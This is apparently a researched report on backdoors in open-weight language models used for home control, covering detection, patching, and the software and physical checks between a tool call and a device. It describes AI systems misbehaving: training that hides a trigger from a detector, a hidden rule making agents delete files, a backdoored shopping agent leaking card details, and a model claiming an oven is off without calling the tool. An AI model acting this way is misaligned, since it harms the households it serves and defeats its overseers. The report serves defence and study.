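The detection method found a word from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models and flagged none of the 6 clean ones. But the test used only fixed phrases as triggers and small models of about 360 million weights. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six. Even a 1% rate would give Hugging Face around 1,800 false alarms across its roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files.

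Khilar also defeated the method by adding a penalty during training for any weights that made the trigger stand out, which an attacker who knew how the method worked could do. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also can't help if the base model itself is malicious, because the subtraction removes whatever the two models share.

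On 4 February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner looks for three signals and that Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate. Khilar reports that the best method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, which appears to refer to this scanner. The scanner relies on backdoored models memorising some of their poisoned training data, so that they sometimes repeat the trigger when they generate text freely.

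This works less well when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts related to the theme, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test didn't include the rest of Microsoft's scanner, which might have extracted more information from that text.

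Someone who can only chat with a model can check it for a backdoor by feeding its answers back to it as new prompts and watching for strange output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this on six fine-tuned open-weight models. Feeding answers back found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but neither method found anything in one of the models. Clean models produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds. Both came from Llama 3.2, so anyone who tested that model for long enough might have wrongly concluded that it had a backdoor.

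A detector can also monitor a running model's internal activity and block suspicious requests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random request containing the trigger higher than a random normal one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). The detectors exceeded 0.94 with a simple trigger, but those that compare internal activity did worse when the trigger depended on context. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once. If those rates held for a household's requests, 50 a day might produce about three false alarms.

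Methods that only read weights also have trouble with larger models. Khilar cites one whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and many local models are at least that large. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, especially if its maker could have tested it against the same scanner.

### From a hidden trigger to a moving device

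A backdoor does nothing to a heater or a lock unless several other things go right for the attacker. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, set out such conditions in August 2026 for what he calls the "Order 66" scenario. The name comes from Star Wars, in which soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders when they receive an order. In his version, many AI agents contain the same hidden rule, and a message makes them delete every file and backup they can reach. His conditions also fit a household if a device takes the place of the files:

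| Condition | What it would mean for a heater | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $I$: someone has planted a hidden rule | The model or its template contains an instruction about heating | Shown in laboratories, for both weights and templates |
| $D$: the rule survives until needed | It still works after further training and quantisation | In BadAgent, success mostly stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning; quantisation is less certain |
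| $T$: the trigger arrives | Someone speaks the phrase, or the model reads it in a message | Shown in laboratories, including with everyday phrases |
| $A$: the model has the authority to act | The home controller carries out its tool calls | Shown for browsers and coding tools; at home it depends on the owner's settings |
| $W$: the target is within reach | The owner has exposed the heater to the model | Assumed; it differs from house to house |
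| $U$: nobody contains the damage in time | The heater stays on, or the attack continues elsewhere | Assumed |

To switch on one heater once, an attacker needs the first five conditions, $I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W$. The sixth determines whether the harm lasts or spreads. To affect many homes through a popular model, the attacker also needs the model to reach those homes ($R_I$) and the trigger to reach them afterwards ($R_T$), which makes eight conditions:

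$$I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U \wedge R_I \wedge R_T$$

Removing any one of these stops this version of the attack. If a local model can only chat, the attack fails at $A$, whatever the model's weights contain. Matsuoka warns against treating the list as a chain of probabilities, because the success rates come from different models and tests. Multiplying the 96% activation rate from one experiment by the 61% hijacking rate from another would give a meaningless number.

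Some experiments combine several of the conditions in one run. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and had it shop in a mock online store. The words "Card Number" and "CVV" on the checkout page served as the trigger, so nobody had to type a secret phrase. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the model sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase as usual. The experiment included the hidden rule, the trigger, the authority and the target, but the researchers installed the model themselves, and the target was a web form. They didn't test whether strangers would download the file or whether a home controller would act on the model's commands.

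In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case that went through the whole sequence and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. This is some reassurance about what has happened so far, but detection is still poor enough that a released model could contain a backdoor that nobody has triggered or found.

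## Correcting a model's behaviour and testing the new version

A supplier may need to correct a model because someone has found a backdoor in it, or because it keeps turning on the oven when a user only mentions dinner. The fault is in the model's weights, not in a line of code that can be replaced, and the weights that cause the oven mistake also help the model set timers and answer questions.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how widely one behaviour can be spread across a model's weights. The researchers quantised Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 7 billion weights, to 4 bits, after which it complied with 42.2% of a set of harmful requests. They then retrained part of it to restore its refusals, starting with the weights that a scoring method rated most important for safety. Updating the top 20% of weights reduced compliance to 13.9%. Updating 60%, about 4 billion weights,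 reduced it to 1.8%, almost as low as updating all of them (1.6%). Another method might need fewer changes, but even 20% is more than a billion weights, too many for anyone to review one by one.

### Five kinds of correction

The supplier can retrain the weights, add an adapter or a learned prefix, change the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), or put a filter outside the model.

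| Correction | What the supplier ships | What else it may change | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | A complete model file, usually several gigabytes | Any behaviour | Reinstall the old file, if someone kept it |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights, often tens or hundreds of megabytes | Any behaviour | Unload it, unless someone has merged it into the weights |
| Learned prefix | A few megabytes of numbers that the model processes before each request | Answers on unrelated subjects | Delete it |
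| System prompt | A few sentences | Tone and other answers; it also takes up room in the prompt | Delete the sentences |
| External filter | Rules, a program or a second model | Nothing in the model, but it may block good requests and slow down replies | Switch it off |

An adapter is small because it stores a change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the corrected matrix is

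$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. The two thin matrices contain $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$, or 0.8%. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but needs more numbers. Chen and colleagues used rank 2,048, at which the thin matrices together contain as many numbers as $W$ itself.

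A filter checks text going into or out of the model. It can be a fixed rule or another model, such as Llama Guard 3, which labels text as safe or unsafe. A filter can stop a bad answer even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed, but only if its rules or training cover that kind of answer.

### A patch made of 50 artificial words

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested the learned prefix as a quick fix between major releases. Before processing a prompt, a model converts each token into a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. The patch is 50 such lists, which the runtime places before the user's prompt. They needn't correspond to real words. Together they contain about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameters. The patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the full model.

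The researchers trained the prefix in three steps and left the model's weights unchanged throughout:

1. A safer model answers a set of prompts.
2. Training adjusts the prefix until the flawed model gives similar answers.
3. Training adjusts it further, so that the patched model favours the safer model's answers over the flawed model's own.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the flawed model gives an answer, and $\pi_P$ the probability with the prefix $P$ in place. For a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and a bad answer $y_b$, the third step tries to make this quantity large:

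$$r = \log\frac{\pi_P(y_s \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_P(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}$$

It grows when the prefix makes the safe answer more likely or the bad answer less likely.

One test used 120 sentence openings that tend to make a model produce abusive text. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each and counted the opening as a failure if any continuation was toxic. Llama-2-7B failed on 99.2% of the openings. It failed on 83.1% with the system prompt "Generate safe responses." and on 12.5% with the prefix. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same model had a failure rate of 43% with a toxicity prefix in another experiment in the same paper.

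The prefix seemed to work even better on harmful requests. Three models that the researchers had deliberately made too compliant gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 requests. A system prompt reduced this to 28.1–57.4%, and the prefix reduced it to zero. However, a model that refused everything would also score zero, and the paper reports tests of general knowledge only for the toxicity prefixes.

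The side effects on those knowledge tests varied between models. Accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, fell from 45.7% to 45.1% for Llama-2-7B and hardly changed for Llama-3-8B. For Aya-23-8B it fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and from 66% to 52% on the computer security questions.

An adapter of rank 16 reduced toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the prefix's 69%, but it had about 200 times as many parameters. It also made the model 24% slower, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. Merging an adapter into the weights removes this slowdown, but the supplier then has to ship a complete model file.

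A supplier that keeps finding flaws will need several patches, and in tests by Arif and colleagues, patches interfered with each other. When they trained the toxicity prefix further to reduce gender bias, the toxic failure rate rose from 43% to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. In an experiment that added refusing harmful requests as a third goal, the rate reached 85%. When they instead averaged three separately trained prefixes, the rate was 99%, and the model gave safe answers to only 8% of harmful requests, compared with 10% without any patch.

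These experiments make it plausible that a small patch could stop the oven mistake, but none of them involved tool calls, so a supplier would have to test such a patch directly.

### How later changes can undo a correction

An owner might fine-tune a corrected model on the names of their rooms and devices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews studies in which fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data removed part of a model's safety training. One study found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work in which researchers picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. Training on these examples also made the model less safe, and an owner could not easily notice the resemblance.

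Quantisation can also undo a correction, because small changes to the weights may disappear in the rounding. If a correction moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.29, for example, both numbers round to 0.3. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had made them forget.

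Chen and colleagues measured the loss for three methods that quantise a model and train it further on a few examples. With ten harmless conversations as the examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave these results:

| Version | Harmful requests it complied with | Chat quality (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.3% | 6.65 |
| 4 bits, LLM-QAT method | 16.9% | 6.71 |
| 4 bits, AQLM method | 18.5% | 6.40 |
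| 4 bits, QLoRA method | 42.3% | 6.40 |

Chat quality barely changed, so someone who tested only that would probably have missed the problem. But the extra training may explain much of the loss, and people who make GGUF files usually convert the weights without it. The paper's closest comparison to that kind of conversion is AWQ, which also involves no further training. The researchers tested AWQ under six sampling settings. Under some of them, even the full-precision model complied with over a quarter of the harmful requests. The 4-bit version complied more often under every setting, by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points.

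Other evidence is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the findings on quantisation after training inconclusive, and cites a study in which moderate quantisation may have made models harder to attack. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can also strengthen refusals by accident, which is a problem if the assistant then refuses reasonable requests. Because it is hard to predict whether quantisation will weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards, even honestly made quantised files need their own tests.

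Chen and colleagues restored most of the 4-bit model's refusals with retraining that took 1.2 hours of graphics-processor time. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during quantisation, so nobody has to repeat the fine-tuning. This would suit people who convert models for home use, but they would have to know that the model needed it.

### Right answers that become wrong

An update can raise a model's average score while making it fail at things it used to do correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this in open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a common size for home use. Their measure is the negative flip rate, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong:

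$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}]$$

For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. The table shows some of the results on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths problems (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval).

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Right answers that became wrong |
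|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) |

In the first row, the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly, but it gained about 430 other right answers, so its average rose slightly. The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old models tended to be less confident about the answers that flipped, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The maths and programming results are harder to dismiss this way, although the programming test is small.

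Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they reported showed a clear gain in accuracy. To do this, a home device would also need room for both models.

Suppliers can try to prevent these losses during training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, and that training an adapter reduced them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that set a maximum negative flip rate for the new model. A supplier could also use such a limit when deciding whether to release a model, and make it much stricter for commands to locks and ovens than for trivia.

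A fixed list of questions may still miss side effects that appear only in conversation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that teaching a model not to give in to unsupported objections can make it worse at accepting real evidence. A home assistant trained this way might insist that it had turned off the right lamp when the user could see that it hadn't.

### What a release test can find

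Suppose a new model makes a certain mistake in a fraction $f$ of commands. If the supplier tests $n$ commands, chosen independently from the kind that users give, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a model makes a mistake on a fraction $f$ of commands, the mistake will not appear in a test of $n$ independent commands with probability $(1 - f)^n$. A test of 3,000 commands has a 95% chance of revealing a mistake that occurs on 0.1% of commands, but only a 26% chance if the mistake is ten times rarer.

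These percentages are too optimistic if the test commands resemble each other. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 commands may reveal little more than testing the original 30. The tester also has to recognise each mistake, which is easy if the wrong light comes on but harder if the model gives a plausible wrong answer.

If one million devices each take ten commands a day, an error rate of 0.1% means 10,000 bad commands daily. Suppliers therefore often use a staged rollout, in which they send the update to a small share of devices first and continue only if they find no problems. If the first stage covers 1% of the million devices, those devices take 100,000 commands a day, about 100 of them bad. The supplier can then stop the rollout before the update reaches the other 99%.

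A staged rollout can also reveal rare mistakes that the release test would probably miss. A mistake that happens once in a million commands has a 0.3% chance of appearing among 3,000 test commands, but about a 50% chance during a week of the first stage.

The supplier still has to hear about the mistake, and it may depend on complaints because it may never see a local model's requests. If users report only one bad command in 100, the 100 bad commands a day in the first stage produce about one report a day, which the supplier might take for a misunderstanding.

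The owner of a self-managed server has no early group of users to learn from, but can keep a list of the household's usual commands and try them on both the old and new models before switching. Testing fifty varied commands gives a 92% chance of revealing a mistake that affects 5% of commands, and a 39% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. Comparing the two models command by command also shows which commands the old model handled correctly but the new one gets wrong.

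The formula fails when someone triggers the fault on purpose. It assumes that commands in the tests and in real use come from the same mix, but an attacker picks the input that causes the fault. If no test contains a backdoor's trigger, $f = 0$ in the tests and the formula gives zero for any $n$, but the fault may appear almost every time the attacker uses the trigger. The same applies to hidden instructions in an email. A staged rollout doesn't solve this, because the attacker can wait until everyone has the update. The supplier needs people who search for such inputs, and if they find none, there is no simple formula for how safe the model is.

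### Copies that a correction doesn't reach

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction but can't change the copies that people already have, and many of these are not the developer's original file. One person may have fine-tuned the model for home control, another may have quantised the result, and a household may have downloaded that. For the correction to reach the household:

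1. The developer publishes corrected weights.
2. The person who fine-tuned the model repeats the work on the new weights and checks that the correction is still there.
3. The person who quantised it converts the new version and tests it.
4. The household learns of the new file and downloads it.

Any of these people may have lost interest. If each of the last three did their part half the time, independently of the others, one household in eight would get the correction.

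A correction published as an adapter or prefix is a smaller download, but it still needs testing on each altered version of the model. The developer trained it for the original weights, so it may work less well on altered ones or have new side effects. Hugging Face's GGUF repositories contain about ten files on average, so a popular model with 20 fine-tuned versions could easily have 200 quantised files that need testing.

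Owners of open-weight models could make the correction themselves instead of waiting for the developer, and the experiments suggest this is technically possible. Training the prefix for Llama-2-7B took about 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time and 1,079 examples. Arif and colleagues also found that the safer model providing the examples could come from another family. When Aya-23 provided them for Llama-2-7B, the toxic failure rate was 8.3%, compared with 18.3% when a safer version of Llama-2 did. An owner could therefore patch an old model after its developer had abandoned it, which is impossible with a closed model unless the vendor helps.

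This argument is good for a company with technical staff but weak for most households. The owner has to know about the flaw, find examples of the right behaviour, run the training and test for side effects. The researchers used graphics processors with about 49 GB of memory each, far more than most home computers have. One volunteer could make a patch and share it with thousands of people, but each of them would have to trust another file from a stranger.

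A correction also works only if the model's owner is willing to use it. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a patch that makes it refuse. They can keep the old weights, and if the correction comes as a separate prefix, they can delete it.

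## What lets a model operate a device, and what stops it

A model's tool call is only a request. Several programs have to act on it before a household device operates, and each of them can reject it. The same checks apply whether the model is working as intended, has been misled or has been tampered with, as long as its commands take the normal route.

Suppose an owner has connected an oven to Home Assistant and written a script called `set_oven`, which takes a temperature in degrees Celsius and sends it to the oven. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* explains that a script the owner exposes becomes a tool the model can call directly. The owner says "set the oven to 250 degrees", and the model produces a call to `set_oven` with the argument 250.

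### From tool call to heating element

| Stage | What it checks | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing reliable, though it may decline to make the call | The owner gets a reply in words and the oven stays off |
| Home Assistant, receiving the call | Whether it offered this tool, and whether 250 is a valid argument | It returns an error to the model, which may try again |
| Home Assistant, contacting the oven | Whether the oven is online and the stored login still works | The script fails and the model gets an error |
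| Network protocol or the manufacturer's server | Whether this controller may operate this oven | The oven or server rejects the command |
| Oven firmware | Whether the temperature is in range, and on some ovens whether someone has pressed a remote-start button | The oven doesn't start |
| Thermal cut-out | Whether the oven is dangerously hot | It cuts the power to the heating element |

The second stage is the first one an owner can rely on. Home Assistant checks every argument against a schema, a description of the values a tool accepts. If the owner has set the script's maximum at 230, a call with 250 fails. The model then receives the error as text and can retry with 230, which might help or might be what the owner was trying to prevent.

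Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the checks, in order. On the normal route, the oven heats only if all of them pass:

$$\text{heat} \iff c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$$

Someone who takes over stage $k$ can skip every check up to that point and needs only $c_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$ to hold. The checks closest to the heating element therefore protect against the most attackers. They also have the least information, since a cut-out receives no data about who asked for the heat or why.

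### What Home Assistant lets a model reach

Home Assistant's standard tools can't perform administrative tasks, and they can access only exposed entities. The second limit is meant to prevent people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*.

Owners can easily miss that a script they expose to the model can also control devices they have not exposed. If a "goodnight" script also opens the garage, the model can open the garage by running it. A script can also be stricter than direct control. For example, `set_oven` can be written to run only when someone is home, and the model can't override that condition because it is enforced by ordinary code.

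Home Assistant describes every entity as opt-in, so a model should have access only to entities the owner has chosen. Owners can check this in the voice assistant settings, which list the exposed entities.

A second way into Home Assistant can give a model much wider powers. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how to connect an outside AI app through MCP, a common standard for giving models tools. The app might be ChatGPT or Claude, which run in the cloud, or OpenCode, a coding program that can also use a local model. Home Assistant offers these apps two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" reaches only exposed entities, while the set called "Home Assistant" can read every entity, log and history, and can perform any action.

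By default, the main address for these apps offers every set, including any that other add-ons contribute later. It requires an administrator's login, but the owner of a home installation is usually the administrator. An owner could leave the front-door lock off the voice assistant's list, then connect a coding program and unintentionally give its model access to the lock. Installations from before this option existed keep their earlier, narrower selection.

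The owner can avoid this by giving the app the separate address for "Device control", which doesn't need an administrator's account. The main address also has a read-only option, which leaves out every tool not marked as harmless. That option doesn't apply to the individual addresses, so an app with an administrator's login could probably get around it by using one of them.

Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a tool with no label counts as destructive. In ordinary use, these labels only advise the model on when to call the tool, so a malicious model can ignore them. Home Assistant's read-only option enforces the labels by withholding destructive tools from the model, but this depends on developers having labelled the tools correctly.

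### Google's rule for locks and doors

When Google first connected its Gemini app to home devices, it did not let the app perform some actions on security devices. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) records the wording at the time, which named gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. For an unsupported action, Gemini gave the user a link to the Google Home app.

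By April 2026, Google's help page had shortened the rule and dropped the list of devices, which doesn't prove that Google relaxed the rule. Gemini can't help with some actions on security devices, such as unlocking a door, and can't complete any security-device action that requires a PIN. It still sends the user to the Google Home app for these. Both versions exclude only "some actions", so neither rules out every command to a lock or camera. Gemini might be allowed to lock a door, for example, but not to unlock it.

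Google's permission is otherwise broad. Connecting the two apps gives Gemini access to the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any that the user adds later or that other people share with them. Home Assistant's standard tools instead work from a list of individual entities. Google also lets Gemini operate blinds and shutters, which are arguably security devices too on a ground floor. Researchers have since used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open someone's shutters.

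On the help page, Google warns people not to rely on Gemini where a device could hurt someone if it failed to start or stop. An oven seems to be such a device. Google's examples of devices Gemini can control include heaters, washers and coffee makers but not ovens, though the list is not meant to be complete.

### Permissions on an iPhone

Apple leaves more of these decisions to the developer of each app. Developers use Apple's App Intents framework to describe their app's actions to Siri and to Shortcuts, the iPhone's automation app. For example, an oven manufacturer's app could declare an action that sets the oven to a requested temperature. When Siri selects the action, the phone runs the app's code, which contacts the oven.

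The developer can require the user to unlock the phone first and make the action pause for confirmation. The code can also reject a temperature, which ends the action with an error before anything is sent to the oven. But the developer has to think of these steps. Unless the developer describes the difference, the framework cannot distinguish a "set temperature" action that warms a fish tank from one that heats an oven.

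### Matter's access lists

The command still has to reach the oven. Some ovens support Matter, a standard that lets household devices from different manufacturers work together over the home network. Each Matter device checks every command against a stored access control list before acting.

An entry in the list has a set of controllers $S_e$, a set of functions $T_e$ and a privilege level $p_e$. The main levels, from lowest to highest, are view, operate, manage and administer. If controller $s$ sends a command for function $c$, which requires level $p(c)$, the device checks whether any entry covers it:

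$$\text{allow}(s, c) \iff \exists\, e:\; s \in S_e \;\wedge\; c \in T_e \;\wedge\; p_e \ge p(c)$$

An oven's access list might let Home Assistant administer the whole oven but let a kitchen wall display only read the temperature. If someone tampers with the display and uses it to send a command to heat the oven, the oven returns an access error and stays off. Controllers prove their identity with certificates, so the display can't simply claim to be Home Assistant.

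A Matter device's access control list identifies controllers, but not the people or models using them. If Home Assistant tells an oven to heat to 250 degrees, the oven handles the command the same way, with Home Assistant's privileges, whether the owner asked for it, the model misheard a request, or the model followed an instruction hidden in an email. The controller that first adds a device also normally becomes its administrator, which lets it change the list. Matter is therefore good at blocking unauthorized controllers but does very little to restrain a model connected to an authorized one.

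After the access check, the firmware checks the value. A Matter oven can publish its lowest and highest temperatures and reject anything outside them. Matter also allows an appliance to accept a remote command to switch off but not one to switch on, and it treats cooktops this way. This seems a sensible default for any appliance with an exposed hot surface, since wrongly switching it on could start a fire, which is much worse than a spoiled meal.

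Many ovens don't use Matter. For these, Home Assistant sends the command over the internet to the manufacturer's server, which checks whether the login allows control of that oven.

### Mistakes that pass every check

A model can also send the wrong command by mistake. Home Assistant catches calls to tools that don't exist and values that don't fit the schema, such as "very hot" where a number is required, but it can't catch a well-formed call that the owner didn't want. For example, an owner following an American recipe might ask for the oven to be set to "250 degrees", meaning 250 °F (121 °C). If the model passes on 250 and the script treats it as Celsius, every later check accepts it because 250 °C is an ordinary oven temperature.

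Other mistakes of this kind include choosing the wrong one of two similarly named heaters, acting on a remark that wasn't a command, and reporting that the oven is off without having called the tool. Home Assistant advises exposing fewer than 25 entities to a small model, which implies that mistakes become more common as the list grows, but the advice includes no error rate. A rate measured in one house might not apply in another, because it depends on the model, its quantisation, the names of the devices and how the household talks.

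Owners can estimate their own rate. If a household gives $n$ commands a day, the model gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong, and the checks catch a fraction $d$ of those mistakes, then the number of wrong actions per day is

$$n \cdot e \cdot (1 - d)$$

If a model handles 20 commands a day with an assumed error rate of 2%, and checks catch half the errors, 0.2 errors a day get through, or 73 a year. That would be a nuisance with lamps but unacceptable with an oven, even though the model would be right 98% of the time.

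The easiest improvement is to let Home Assistant's built-in matcher try each command first, so the model handles fewer of them. Clear device names help both the matcher and the model. For the oven, the owner can specify the temperature unit in the tool's description and have the script read the temperature back before the oven starts.

### Asking the user first

A confirmation step can catch both mistakes and malicious calls, but only if a program outside the model enforces it. If an owner just adds "always ask before using the oven" to the model's standing instructions, the model will probably comply most of the time. But a tampered model can ignore the instruction, and text claiming that the owner has already agreed may mislead an intact one.

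Claude asks for permission before it uses one of Home Assistant's tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. Such a prompt is useful if it shows the actual call, such as `set_oven` with 250. If it shows only the model's description of the call, a malicious model can describe a different one. People also get tired of approving routine actions such as turning on a lamp, and if they press "always allow" to stop the interruptions, they remove the check for every later call to that tool.

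Google avoids some of this in the way it handles locks. When a user asks Gemini to unlock a door, it sends them to the Google Home app to do it themselves, rather than asking for confirmation and then unlocking the door. This is slower, but few people unlock doors remotely very often.

If an oven has a remote-start button, someone must press it by hand before the oven will accept a remote command to heat. No software in the house can do this, and the person pressing the button will probably notice a fire hazard, such as a cardboard box on top of the oven.

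### Limits outside the normal route

The checks described so far apply to commands sent through the home controller. An attacker may try to reach the oven directly or with someone else's login.

Network separation deals with the first of these. The owner puts household devices on their own network, often a guest Wi-Fi network, and sets the router to let only the home controller contact them. A compromised laptop or camera elsewhere in the house, or a computer on the internet, then can't send commands to the oven. This doesn't stop a bad command from the controller itself, because the oven has to accept the controller's commands.

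Limited credentials reduce the harm from a stolen login. If the oven, the vacuum cleaner and the lock each have separate credentials, an attacker who steals the vacuum's can operate only the vacuum. But a home controller usually holds the credentials for everything it controls, so an attacker who breaks into it gets them all.

The last protection is physical. A thermal cut-out is a heat-sensitive switch on the wire to the heating element. Often it contains a small metal disc that snaps into a different shape when it gets too hot and breaks the circuit. It has no software and no network connection. If $R$ means that the firmware has switched on the element and $T$ is the temperature at the cut-out, then

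$$\text{element on} \iff R \;\wedge\; T < T_{\max}$$

No message can change the oven's cut-out temperature, $T_{\max}$. But the manufacturer has to set it above the temperatures people cook at, so although the cut-out prevents overheating beyond that limit, it won't stop an oven from reaching 250 °C at three in the morning with a plastic tray inside.

The table compares these protections in a house where a separate AI app, such as OpenCode, connects the model to Home Assistant. In the voice setup described earlier, Home Assistant both connects the model and controls the home, so the last column applies to an attacker who compromises it.

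| Protection | If the model is malicious | If the connecting program is compromised | If the home controller is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure settings and argument checks in the controller | Work | Work unless the program's login allows other requests | Fail |
| Confirmation shown by the connecting program | Works if it shows the real command | Fails | Fails |
| Network separation | Doesn't affect commands sent through the controller | Stops direct contact with devices, but not commands through the controller | Fails for the devices it controls |
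| A credential for one device | Limits the model to that device | Limits the attacker to that device | Fails if the controller holds all the credentials |
| Matter access list | Treats the command as the controller's own | Treats the command as the controller's own | Limits the controller to its listed rights, but an administrator can change them |
| Limits in the device's firmware | Work | Work | Work unless the controller can change the settings or the firmware |
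| Thermal cut-out | Works | Works | Works |

People connecting a model put most of their effort into the safeguards in the first two rows. These are worth having because, in an ordinary house, a misled or mistaken model is far more likely than a compromised controller. But they don't stop an attacker who starts further along the route, as happened twice in 2026 without any rogue model.

### One login, nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners

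In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. According to Popular Science, he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers also accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and obtain maps of the homes they cleaned.

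A server should check two things before it answers a request about device $d$ from someone with token $t$. The token has to be valid, and the device has to be in $D(t)$, the set of devices belonging to that person:

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{valid}(t) \;\wedge\; d \in D(t)$$

DJI's servers in effect skipped the second condition. Azdoufal had a genuine token for his own vacuum, and DJI had failed to limit it to that vacuum. He hadn't guessed a password or stolen anyone's login.

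The owners could have done little about this. Network separation wouldn't have helped, because the vacuum needs an open connection to DJI's cloud, and requests through DJI's server use that connection. A firmware limit wouldn't have helped either, because showing the camera's picture is a normal function. Covering the lens would have blocked the view, but the robot would have had trouble finding its way.

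The coding assistant saved Azdoufal some work, but a patient person could have found the flaw without it. He told The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI says it had already found the problem itself in late January. It corrected the flaw with updates on 8 and 10 February. Because the vacuums depended on the manufacturer's server, the flaw exposed all of them, but DJI could also protect them all without owners having to install anything.

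### Supermarket freezers at 50 °C

Early on 12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in about 700 French supermarkets. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours. The supermarket chain Intermarché estimated that it lost tens of millions of euros in one day. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) summarises a French government report of at least 15 fires.

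A second wave in early November affected businesses in at least 11 European countries. France has attributed the October attack to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denies it, and as of 25 November, nobody had publicly attributed the November wave, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

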